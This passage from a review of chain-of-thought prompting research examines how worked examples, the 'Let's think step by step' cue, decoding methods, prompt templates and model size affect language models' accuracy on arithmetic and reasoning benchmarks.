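Arithmetic examples work in several styles. Two more co-authors of Wei and colleagues' paper wrote their own steps for the same eight questions, instructed only to write down the reasoning that led to the answer, and the original writer produced a terser version. The team also drew three random sets of eight short problems from GSM8K's training data, where crowd workers had written the solutions. LaMDA solved between 11.1% and 17.6% of GSM8K problems with these six alternatives, compared with 14.3% with the original examples and 6.5% with examples that gave only the answers. Shuffling the order of the examples made little difference.

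Most of the gain over direct-answer examples came from the first two worked examples, as the selection view predicts. Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 solved 84.8% of MultiArith problems with two worked examples and 93.0% with eight. With direct-answer examples, it solved about 34% with either number.

Who wrote the examples mattered more on less familiar tasks. On the coin task, LaMDA scored 99.6% with the original examples but 77.5% and 71.4% with those of the other two co-authors. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a chain of thought that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Word problems are common in textbooks, so examples may only have to show that the text is a solution to one. For a rarer task, the examples may have to supply a procedure that the model can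 follow, as they did in Stechly and colleagues' block-stacking tests.

### Steps that do not follow

If examples only indicate the kind of text, their reasoning should not have to be correct. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this by rewriting the steps in all eight arithmetic examples so that they no longer justified the answer. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same answer, 39.

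They also made versions in which the numbers, the words or both were either in the wrong order or taken from a different problem. In one version with material from a different problem, the solution to Leah's problem is about the length of Patricia's hair. The table gives accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions.

| Steps in the examples | text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | PaLM (base model) |
|---|---|---|
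| None | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Valid | 48.5% | 37.0% |
| Invalid, but relevant and in order | 39.5% | 31.8% |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| Words out of order | 25.8% | 21.9% |
| Both out of order | 23.1% | 24.1% |
| Numbers from another problem | 27.5% | 21.2% |
| Words from another problem | 32.8% | 20.4% |
| Both from another problem | 11.0% | 16.4% |

Wang and colleagues say that invalid steps can keep over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones. That compares the raw scores, and on the same measure text-davinci-002 would keep 32% with no steps at all. A better measure is the share of the gain:

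share kept = (altered steps − no steps) / (valid steps − no steps)

Examples with invalid reasoning still produce about 73% of the gain for text-davinci-002 (24.1 / 33.1) and about 76% for PaLM (16.8 / 22.0). Valid reasoning therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain, which is more than the headline suggests.

Text-davinci-002 did not copy the bad logic in invalid examples. When it reached the right answer, its steps were almost always valid. When it made mistakes, they were of the same kinds as with valid examples. It did copy other faults. When both the numbers and the words in the examples came from another problem, 15 of the 20 replies that Wang and colleagues read were irrelevant to the question, and many were about the same few subjects, such as cats and dogs. When the words in the examples were out of order, 14 of 20 replies were out of order too.

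The selection view can explain why the model copied some faults and not others, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. A web page could plausibly have solutions that don't match its questions, for instance if someone joined two worksheets badly. A page of nonsense that reaches the right answer every time is very unlikely, so even eight examples may not be enough for the model to treat the text as one. It is more likely to treat the text as ordinary solutions.

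In the relevance tests, replacing the numbers also changed the answers. In Leah's problem, the version with numbers from elsewhere ends with 21 instead of 39. Either the wrong answers or the irrelevant steps could therefore have lowered performance. Replacing only the words left the answer correct, and PaLM still lost about three-quarters of its gain.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's results on PaLM 62B mostly agree. GSM8K accuracy was 27.4% with full worked examples and 10.1% with direct answers. It was 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers in the examples, and 24.4% when the equations were false, as in 5 + 3 = 7. It fell to 16.6% when the steps didn't match the question, such as steps about Teddy's cookies after a question about Shawn's toys. With those mismatched examples, the model often reasoned about something similar to the subject of the new question, such as sweaters instead of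 apples.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's sports task is an important exception. The model had to decide whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, and the steps named the athlete's sport and the sport that the action belongs to. False facts in the examples cut accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0%, slightly below chance and far below the 71.1% for direct answers. They suggest that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers. The reasoning in this task consists almost entirely of facts, so false examples may well make the text look like one that gets sports facts wrong.

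These tests are weak evidence against the computing view because they change the examples, not the steps the model writes for the new question. Those steps were usually valid and could still hold intermediate results. The tests are also not a direct test of Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that intermediate text need not make sense, since the models in that group's maze experiments had learned to write irrelevant steps themselves.

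### Examples from another task

Kojima and colleagues made a larger change, giving text-davinci-002 valid examples from a different task. The examples came from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and their steps typically rule out the options that don't fit. The test questions came from AQuA, which is also multiple-choice, and MultiArith, where the answers are numbers.

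| Test questions | No examples, direct answer | Commonsense examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 22.4% | 31.9% | 39.0% |
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 27.0% | 88.2% |

The commonsense examples brought 57% of the available gain on AQuA but only 13% on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues conclude that the model uses examples mainly to infer the answer format, which the commonsense examples share with AQuA but not with MultiArith.

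The evidence for this is thin because it comes from two pairs of tasks, each run once. The commonsense examples helped about equally, by 9.5 percentage points on AQuA and 9.3 on MultiArith. The two tasks differed in how much more the matched examples added. Some of the MultiArith failures may also have been only formatting errors, in which the model reasoned correctly but answered with an option letter when the question had no options.

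With the same model, worked examples with invalid reasoning about the right kind of problem kept 73% of the gain on GSM8K, while examples with valid reasoning about the wrong kind kept 13% on MultiArith. The benchmarks and baselines differ, but a gap this large suggests that the examples' resemblance to the task matters more than the validity of their reasoning.

### Examples and newer models

Later models depend less on the details of the worked examples. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google further trained on chain-of-thought solutions, scored 63.8% on GSM8K with valid examples, 64.4% with invalid ones and 64.5% with completely irrelevant ones. With examples that gave only the answer, it scored 21.8%. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 solved 79.2% and 89.5% of GSM8K problems with Wang and colleagues' invalid examples, almost the same as with valid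 ones.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instruction-tuned models need examples at all, using GSM8K and a harder benchmark, MATH. The models included Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, so the study compared step-by-step prompting with and without examples.

On GSM8K, worked examples raised scores mainly by teaching models where to put the answer. The standard scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer, but without examples the models often put the answer in a box and then wrote more. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, prompts without examples scored as well as prompts with them, or better, in most cases.

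Examples with solutions written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than the traditional eight, but rarely better than no examples. For Qwen2.5-72B, replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" often made no difference, which suggests that it made little use of them. Worked examples still clearly helped older or weaker models such as Llama 2 7B and the smallest Llama 3.2, even with the corrected scoring.

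None of this is evidence about base models, which may still need the examples to make them write steps.

Reasoning models can even do worse with examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) attributes this partly to copying between questions that look alike. In its illustration, an example and a test question both mention the digits 1 to 8, and the test question is about divisibility by 22. The model borrows the example's idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18. This shortcut doesn't necessarily lead to an error. If the test question uses each digit once, the digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 then forces the two sums of alternate digits to be equal, at 18 each.

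*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) finds a different pattern with dozens or hundreds of worked examples in the prompt. The examples mainly help reasoning models, and results for other models are unstable. Choosing examples that resemble the test question works for tasks that need no reasoning but fails for reasoning tasks, because similar questions can need different procedures. The order of the examples also matters more as their number grows, whereas it mattered little in Wei and colleagues' eight-example prompts.

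When researchers control a model's training data, they can more easily test whether examples can teach it something it never learned. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter model trained on no mathematics beyond American fifth grade. Handwritten worked examples modestly improved its performance on problems up to that level but not beyond it, although they made its replies shorter and more like the examples.

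## What "Let's think step by step" changes

With a base model, the zero-shot cue is a cleaner test of document framing than a few-shot prompt because it contains no examples. But the best-known results come from text-davinci-002, which is instruction-tuned.

### One phrase, many benchmarks

Kojima and colleagues illustrate the cue with a problem about a juggler who has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. When GPT-3 had to answer at once, it gave the number of blue golf balls as 8. After the cue, it wrote that there were 8 golf balls and then that 4 of them were blue.

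"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" tested text-davinci-002 on twelve benchmarks with two kinds of answer phrase. One named the expected format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is", and the other was just "The answer is".

| Benchmark | Direct, format named | Cue, format named | Direct, plain phrase | Cue, plain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% | 22.7% | 79.3% |
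| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| AddSub (mostly one step) | 72.2% | 69.6% | 77.0% | 74.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% | 29.7% | 52.9% |
| Coin flips | 12.8% | 91.4% | 53.8% | 87.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% | 72.6% | 64.0% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 12.7% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 52.3% |

Either phrase produces large gains on MultiArith and GSM8K. The cue did not help on AddSub, where worked examples did not help PaLM either.

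The baseline is less reliable on yes-or-no questions. Guessing would get about half the coin flips right, so a score of 12.8% probably means that many replies contained no usable yes or no. The plain phrase raised the score to 53.8% without any written reasoning. The cue therefore adds about 34 points on coin flips instead of 79, and its apparent gain on StrategyQA disappears.

On CommonsenseQA, the cue lowered accuracy. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Text-davinci-002 wrote that the car would be in a child's room, which would be in a house, and answered "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had given without the cue. Questions like this call for the most typical answer and have no intermediate result worth writing down. In other replies, the model gave arguments for several options without choosing one.

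The cue also doesn't indicate where a solution should end. In one MultiArith problem, 15 people eat at a restaurant where adults pay $5 and the 8 children eat free. After the cue, text-davinci-002 correctly worked out that 7 adults would pay $35, then added the 8 children and answered 43. Among the wrong replies they read, Kojima and colleagues found an unnecessary step like this in 10% of those written after the cue and 2.4% of those written after worked examples.

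Combining the cue with worked examples improved accuracy little. Putting the cue at the start of every worked solution in an eight-example prompt changed accuracy from 93.0% to 92.8% on MultiArith and from 48.7% to 51.5% on GSM8K. The selection view predicts this, because eight worked solutions already show what kind of text should follow.

### The cue on base models

Text-davinci-002 may have learned to write out steps during instruction tuning. Kojima and colleagues considered this and noted that OpenAI's published account of its instruction data shows no special effort to teach multi-step reasoning, though they acknowledged that few details were public. Their own comparison on MultiArith is more informative.

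| Prompt | Original GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (base) | text-davinci-001 (instruction-tuned) | text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Eight examples, direct answers | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| Zero-shot cue | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight worked examples | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

The cue added 15.7 points for the original GPT-3 and 61 for text-davinci-002. Since the newer model is better at everything in the table, a fairer comparison is how much of the gain from worked examples the cue achieves by itself:

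share = (cue − direct answer) / (worked examples − direct answer)

The accuracy gain from adding "Let's think step by step" was 38% of the gain from worked examples for the original GPT-3 (15.7 / 41.0 points) and 81% for text-davinci-002 (61.0 / 75.3). For text-davinci-001 it was 138%, meaning the cue helped more than the worked examples.

Compared with the original GPT-3, text-davinci-001's accuracy was 29 points higher with the cue but 7.5 points lower with worked examples. Instruction tuning seems to have changed how the model responds to a phrase like the cue, because simply making it better at arithmetic should have raised both scores. This is one benchmark, however, and OpenAI did not publish the size of text-davinci-001, so the two models may differ in other ways.

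The cue improved the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a base model, much more than that of GPT-3. PaLM's accuracy rose from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K and from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith. The GSM8K gain was 69% as large as the gain from Wei and colleagues' worked examples. PaLM had not been trained to follow instructions, so such training cannot explain the result.

The claim that the cue works by framing alone is therefore partly right. Framing is enough to produce a large gain in PaLM and a modest one in GPT-3, but the famous jump from 17.7% to 78.7% also depends on instruction tuning. Even in the original GPT-3, the cue left much of the model's ability unused, since worked examples brought the same model to 44.3%. Perhaps the cue often failed to start a worked solution, or perhaps it started worse ones. Counting the replies that contained working would help to decide, but Kojima and colleagues did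 not report such a count. (Most of the smaller models they tried gained little or nothing.)

PaLM's individual replies look like those of a model continuing a document. On GSM8K, adding the cue changed 35.3% of all answers from wrong to right and 4.8% from right to wrong. Some of the new errors occurred because the cue made PaLM 540B write one newline after another. Kojima and colleagues attribute this to instability in the model and report no fix. A blank line can plausibly follow a complete sentence, and a run of blank lines can make another the most likely continuation, which greedy decoding then selects.

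In another problem, PaLM had to calculate how much feed some chickens should get in their last meal of the day. It correctly reached 20 cups, then began to introduce an example of the distributive property, as a textbook might. It then gave 12 in response to the second prompt, which asks for the final answer.

### Sixteen ways to open a reply

Kojima and colleagues also compared sixteen openings on MultiArith, again with text-davinci-002. Thirteen of them appear here, with the direct answer for comparison.

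| Opening of the reply | Kind of wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | Invitation to reason | 78.7% |
| "First," | Fragment of an explanation | 77.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | Invitation to reason | 72.2% |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | Unusual invitation | 70.3% |
| "Let's think" | Unfinished invitation | 57.5% |
| "Before we dive into the answer," | Fragment that delays the answer | 55.7% |
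| "The answer is after the proof." | Description of a layout | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | Discouragement | 18.8% |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | Invitation to fail | 18.7% |
| None (direct answer) | Answer phrase only | 17.7% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | Irrelevant remark | 17.5% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | Irrelevant remark | 15.5% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | Irrelevant remark | 13.1% |
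| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | Misleading fragment | 9.3% |

The third phrase comes from Reynolds and McDonell.

The model could be obeying an instruction or continuing the text in its genre. All the openings come after "A:", so they read as the answerer's own words rather than a request from the questioner. An instruction-tuned model might still treat them as instructions, so only some of the wordings help show which explanation is right.

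The cue "First," is the best evidence that the model is continuing a genre. It contains no instruction, yet the model solved only about 8 fewer problems out of 600 with it than with "Let's think step by step." An answer to a mathematics question that begins with "First," will almost certainly continue with a procedure. "Before we dive into the answer," and "The answer is after the proof." also contain no instruction, and both scored far higher than asking for the answer directly.

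The result for "Let's think" supports the same conclusion. The model scored 21 points lower with this phrase than with the full cue, though a model that obeyed instructions would have nearly as much reason to think after either. One test problem asks how long Megan's 16 pieces of candy will last if she eats 8 a day. Because the phrase has no full stop, text-davinci-002 finished the sentence with "about this in terms of days" and then answered 16.

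The prompt "Don't think. Just feel." doesn't show whether the model is following an instruction or continuing a document, because the model would answer immediately in either case. The prompt to think step by step but reach an incorrect answer is equally ambiguous, but it does show that the words "step by step" don't improve answers wherever they occur. On the candy problem, text-davinci-002 wrote steps that led to the correct answer of 3 days, then declared it incorrect and settled on 4.

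The detective phrase is harder for the genre account to explain. Probably few worked solutions open that way, yet the phrase reached 70.3% accuracy. It contains "step by step", which may have been enough to suggest a worked solution, but a model that understood the request would also do well.

To test the selection view's prediction about cue wording, researchers would need to know how much more likely each opening is to appear before worked solutions than before other text. Kojima and colleagues did not measure this, and they tried the sixteen openings only on text-davinci-002, whose training may have included many replies that start with "First,". Running the same comparison on PaLM or the original GPT-3 would be a much better test of genre.

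The irrelevant remarks scored between 13% and 18%, no better than the direct answer, so a few extra words alone do not help. Some of their correct answers were accidental. After the remark about the restaurant, text-davinci-002 wrote that Megan's candy would last 2.2 days, and the second prompt turned this into 2, the correct answer.

### Finding the steps without the cue

If the cue only makes worked solutions more likely, a base model should already give them some probability without it. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, left out the cue and looked for such solutions by changing how they selected tokens.

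Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, starts from a question followed by "A:", takes the ten most likely first tokens of the reply, and continues greedily from each to produce ten replies. In one example, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses. The greedy reply of the base model PaLM-2 Large was $60. Several alternatives gave the same answer in slightly different words. The tenth began with "We", explained the calculation and reached the correct answer, $64.

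The program then has to choose among the ten. The total probability of each reply is a poor guide. Wang and Zhou instead measured how confident the model was in the tokens of its final answer:

Δ = average over the answer tokens of (probability of the likeliest token − probability of the second likeliest)

For the question about Kylar's glasses, Δ was 0.994 for the reply with working and 0.029 for the greedy one. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, the reply with the highest Δ contained a chain of thought 88% of the time. A reply with working has often stated the result before the final answer, so Δ may be high simply because the model is copying that number, rather than because of confidence in the reasoning.

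The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for two base models.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no cue | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority answer of ten samples, no cue | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding, no cue | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Greedy decoding with the zero-shot cue | 17.5% | 75.1% |

On PaLM-2 Large, chain-of-thought decoding gained 28.4 points, about 70% of the 40.3 points gained with the cue "Let's think step by step". On Mistral-7B, it gained about twice as much as the cue did. This is strong evidence that base models can produce step-by-step working without a cue. The comparison is uneven, though, because the decoding method generates ten replies and selects the one that looks best.

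Worked solutions often start from one of the ten most likely first tokens, but ordinary sampling seldom produces them, so they are probable continuations only in a limited sense. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate document selection, 5% of replies contain working. At that rate, ten samples will include at least one such reply only 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and direct answers will nearly always win a vote. Trying each of the ten most likely first tokens once gives the less likely ones the same chance as the rest.

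Wang and Zhou attribute the preference for immediate answers to pretraining text in which most questions are simple, but they did not measure this.

Despite the paper's title, the experiments still use some framing. They needed the "Q:" and "A:" labels because a base model would otherwise continue the question. The first token matters so much for a similar reason. Once a reply to a word problem begins with a number, the rest follows as a direct answer, and changing a later token seldom corrects it.

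*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) reports that the ten candidates often fall into clusters of very similar wrong replies, like the several versions of $60. Its program therefore picks first tokens at ranks taken from the Fibonacci sequence, where the gaps keep growing. It also branches again at the first point in each reply where the model's confidence drops to a minimum.

Reasoning was much harder to find on artificial tasks. With two possible coin flips, chain-of-thought decoding raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, because the model simulated the flips one by one but lost track of the coin. On nested arithmetic, the model tended to calculate from left to right instead of in the correct order. Wang and Zhou found that correct chains were common when a solution took one or two steps and rare when it took three or more. They argue that worked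 examples do teach the model a procedure on such tasks.

### Templates and reinforcement learning

Interest in prompting base models revived in 2025, after DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. This kind of training needs a template, the fixed text placed around each question. If the base model never produces a correct answer inside the template, there is nothing to reward.

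In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from the competition-style MATH benchmark, using three kinds of prompt. DeepSeek's template introduces a conversation in which an assistant thinks about the problem and then answers, with tags marking each part. The Qwen template uses chat formatting and includes an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The third prompt was the question alone. Another language model classified each reply as an answer to the question or a mere continuation of the text.

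As document framing predicts, the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with DeepSeek's template than with the bare question. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero was trained, answered least often without a template, so Liu and colleagues describe it as nearly a pure base model.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, answered every bare question, and the two mathematics versions scored highest with no template. The table gives their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks under greedy decoding.

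| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The larger model scored about 60% higher, in relative terms, with the bare question than with four examples, but it scored zero with a template that describes thinking before answering. The template's unfamiliar tags may have led the model to format its replies in a way the scoring program could not read, or to write something other than a solution, since weaker reasoning can hardly explain so steep a fall.

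Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data includes question-and-answer pairs from a chat model, although their exact layout is a guess. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly attributes the Qwen2.5 models' ability to follow instructions to synthetic pretraining data, and warns that these models may not represent base models in general.

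This matters for the definition of a base model as well as for prompting. The Qwen2.5 models were trained to predict the next token, but some of their training text was very close to instruction-tuning data. Their behaviour supports the selection view's prediction that a model trained on more worked solutions should need less prompting to write them. It is poor evidence of how a model trained only on ordinary books and web pages would behave.

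DeepSeek-V3-Base is better evidence on that point. With DeepSeek's template, and before any reinforcement learning, it sometimes checked and corrected itself in replies containing "wait" and "Aha!". Researchers had attributed such moments in R1-Zero to reinforcement learning. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, the base model interrupted its calculation with the stage direction "awkward silence", wrote that it was overthinking, and started again. Such a passage might appear in a conversation written for comic effect, but not in a textbook solution.

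Liu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three prompts, rewarding only correct final answers. All three versions reached about 40% when the training questions were varied enough. This was about 32 points above the model's score before reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's template, but only about 7 points above its earlier score with the bare question. Much of the apparent improvement with the template came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

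The choice of training questions also mattered more with DeepSeek's mismatched template, where the model performed worse after training on a narrow set of questions. With the Qwen template, training on nothing harder than GSM8K gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on the harder test problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that when the template suits the model, this training mostly reinforces reasoning the model can already produce and adds little new knowledge. In terms of the mixture formula, reinforcement learning can make worked solutions likely after almost any opening, even one that at first made them rare.

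## How the gain depends on model size and training data

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that worked examples raised accuracy only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues therefore called chain-of-thought prompting an emergent ability, one that small models lack and that extrapolating from their performance would not predict.

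Kojima and colleagues found much the same with the zero-shot cue. The table combines results from both studies for two series of base models, GPT-3 on MultiArith and PaLM on GSM8K.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer, no examples | Zero-shot cue | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 0.3 billion | 2.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Original GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Original GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
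| Original GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.3% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 2.1% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 7.0% | 10.5% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 12.5% | 43.0% | 56.9% |

Kojima and colleagues tested no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the sudden rise could have begun anywhere in that 26-fold range. PaLM is an exception to the 100-billion-parameter rule, since worked examples raised its 62-billion model's score on GSM8K from 9.6% with answer-only examples to 29.9%. On the easier MultiArith problems, they raised that model's score from 7.3% to 73.7%, and even the 8-billion model's score rose from 4.2% to 15.8%. The size at which chain of thought starts to help therefore depends on the problems.

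The gain also depends on the prompt. In PaLM 540B, the five-word cue produced 69% of the improvement that worked examples produced over a direct answer without examples. In PaLM 62B, it produced only 15% (3.5 of 22.9 points). The smaller model could evidently write useful solutions, but the cue was not enough to get them. The model may have needed more evidence about the kind of text, or a pattern to follow.

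### Which errors larger models avoid

To see what improves with model size, Wei and colleagues examined 45 problems that PaLM 62B had got wrong. Twenty of the errors were misreadings of the question, 18 were single missing steps, and the other seven were errors such as invented facts and repetitive text. PaLM 540B avoided a substantial share of each kind.

One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces Tracy can cut from 4 feet of wire. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8. In another problem, four schools each send a girls' and a boys' basketball team, with five players and a coach per team. PaLM 62B counted the 40 players correctly but added only four coaches, while PaLM 540B reached the correct total of 48 people. These comparisons slightly overstate the larger model's advantage, because even a model no better than PaLM 62B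 would probably solve some problems that PaLM 62B happened to miss.

Some small models' losses have less to do with reasoning. On AQuA, where guessing among five options scores 20%, worked examples lowered the smallest LaMDA model's score from 23.5% to 8.3%. Bad reasoning alone should not push a score so far below chance. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer the scoring program could read, which would explain the drop.

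### A sudden ability or a strict score

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that models improve smoothly with size and that all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look sudden.

Their argument starts from the observation that a model's average error in predicting a token tends to fall smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows. Suppose that it follows (N/c)^α, where *c* is positive and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

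p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If an answer has *L* tokens, all of which must be right, and each is right with independent probability *p*, the probability of a correct answer is about p^L. The table uses invented values, with *c* = 1 billion and α = −0.5.

| Parameters | One token right | Five tokens all right | Twenty tokens all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 37% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 10 billion | 73% | 21% | 0.2% |
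| 100 billion | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 1,000 billion | 97% | 85% | 53% |

Models improve steadily as they grow, although the scores in the last column make an ability seem to appear at around 100 billion parameters. A score that counts wrong tokens would show the steady improvement.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. If a model raises its probability for the correct option from 0.49 to 0.51 on a two-option question, its mark on that question goes from 0 to 1, but its Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, barely changes.

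Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits, but the number of token corrections needed fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

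None of these language experiments measured the gain from chain of thought, but GSM8K scoring is also all-or-nothing. If every problem took four independent steps, PaLM's scores with worked examples would correspond to per-step success rates of 45%, 74% and 87% at the three sizes. These rates would improve much more steadily than the scores.

The scoring argument is less helpful for explaining why chain of thought overtakes direct answers. A direct answer to a word problem is only a few tokens long, so strict scoring hardly penalises it, while a chain has far more places where an error can occur. If the steps were no easier than the whole problem, chain of thought would do worse than direct answers at every model size. It does better in large models because a single written step is much easier for them than the whole calculation at once.

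Later results also give reason to doubt that the jumps are only a product of scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and scored them on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve once the pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting text) fell below a certain point. The last two measures are continuous, so strict scoring cannot have created the turning point.

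*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that some tasks still show jumps under other measures, including modular arithmetic and translation into a phonetic alphabet. It also criticises the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used, which divides the total improvement by a typical step between sizes. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give (90 − 5) / 10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last step is plainly a jump.

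Chance in training may also produce jumps in performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed that sets their starting point. On sums longer than those in training, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, even under a continuous measure. A larger model may therefore look suddenly better because it happened to learn the solution in its one training run.

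*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of improvements with scale as contested. For chain of thought, the dispute is more about how abruptly the gain appears than about whether size matters, since worked examples raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K by 39 points and lowered PaLM 8B's by about one.

### What the three explanations predict about size

If the prompt selects a kind of document, a small model should write out steps when prompted but gain little, because it is not much more accurate in worked solutions than in answer lists. This fits the fluent but illogical chains of thought that small models write. The selection view explains less about why accuracy in worked solutions rises with model size, except that larger models predict all kinds of text better.

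The computing view predicts that the gain will rise and then fall as models improve, because very weak models get too many steps wrong and very strong ones can solve short problems without writing out the steps. PaLM's gains from worked examples on MultiArith fit this pattern. They were 11.6 points at 8 billion parameters, 66.4 at 62 billion and 52.5 at 540 billion. The gain fell at 540 billion because the accuracy of direct answers had risen to 42.2%. On the harder GSM8K problems, the gain was still growing at 540 billion.

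On the copying view, size should matter mainly because a larger model can store more patterns, and should help little on problems unlike the training text or the examples. The task of joining the last letters of the words in a name partly tests this. Given examples with two-word names, PaLM 62B solved 59.6% of three-word names and 13.4% of four-word names, while PaLM 540B solved 94.8% and 63.0%. The larger model was better at handling names longer than those in its examples, though only by one or two words.

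*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a related proposal by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. On that account, larger models do better partly because they are better at using a prompt. Consistent with this, PaLM responds much more strongly to the cue at 540 billion parameters than at 62 billion.

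### Training text against parameter count

Early results show that parameter count poorly predicts the gain across model families. On GSM8K, worked examples added 20.3 points for PaLM 62B, 7.8 for LaMDA 137B and 0.3 for UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model. Codex, which OpenAI built for writing code, gained 43.4 points, more than PaLM 540B, but the published table did not give its size. The families also differ in training text, amount of training and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the text.

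Pretraining loss depends on both model size and training data, so a small model that trains for longer or on more suitable text can reach a lower loss than a larger one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* therefore defines an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that appears in models with lower loss but not in those with higher loss. But average loss does not show which texts a model predicts well, and the gain from chain-of-thought prompting should depend more on how well the model predicts worked solutions than on how well it predicts film reviews.

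Prystawski and colleagues' experiments most clearly separate the effect of training text from that of model size. Their small networks all had the same design, so only the training text determined whether written steps helped. This result may not fully apply to English, where a larger model also learns more from the same text.

Results for newer base models follow the same pattern. In Wang and Zhou's tests, the cue raised Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K by 7.6 points, but raised the score of PaLM 62B, which has about nine times as many parameters, by 3.5. Mistral's developers did not publish its training data, so the comparison does not show why the smaller model gained more.

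The Qwen2.5-Math models are more informative because their pretraining data is known to include question-and-answer pairs. Even the version with 1.5 billion parameters wrote solutions to bare questions, so its failure to gain from prompting did not mean that it was too small to reason in writing. But Qwen's developers changed several things at once, including the amount of mathematical text, so this case does not isolate the effect of worked solutions. That would require comparing two models of the same size that differ only in whether their training text includes worked solutions.

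Suitable training text can increase the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting by making the steps a model writes more reliable. It can also remove the gain by leading the model to write those steps without being prompted to, so that results with and without the chain-of-thought prompt no longer differ.

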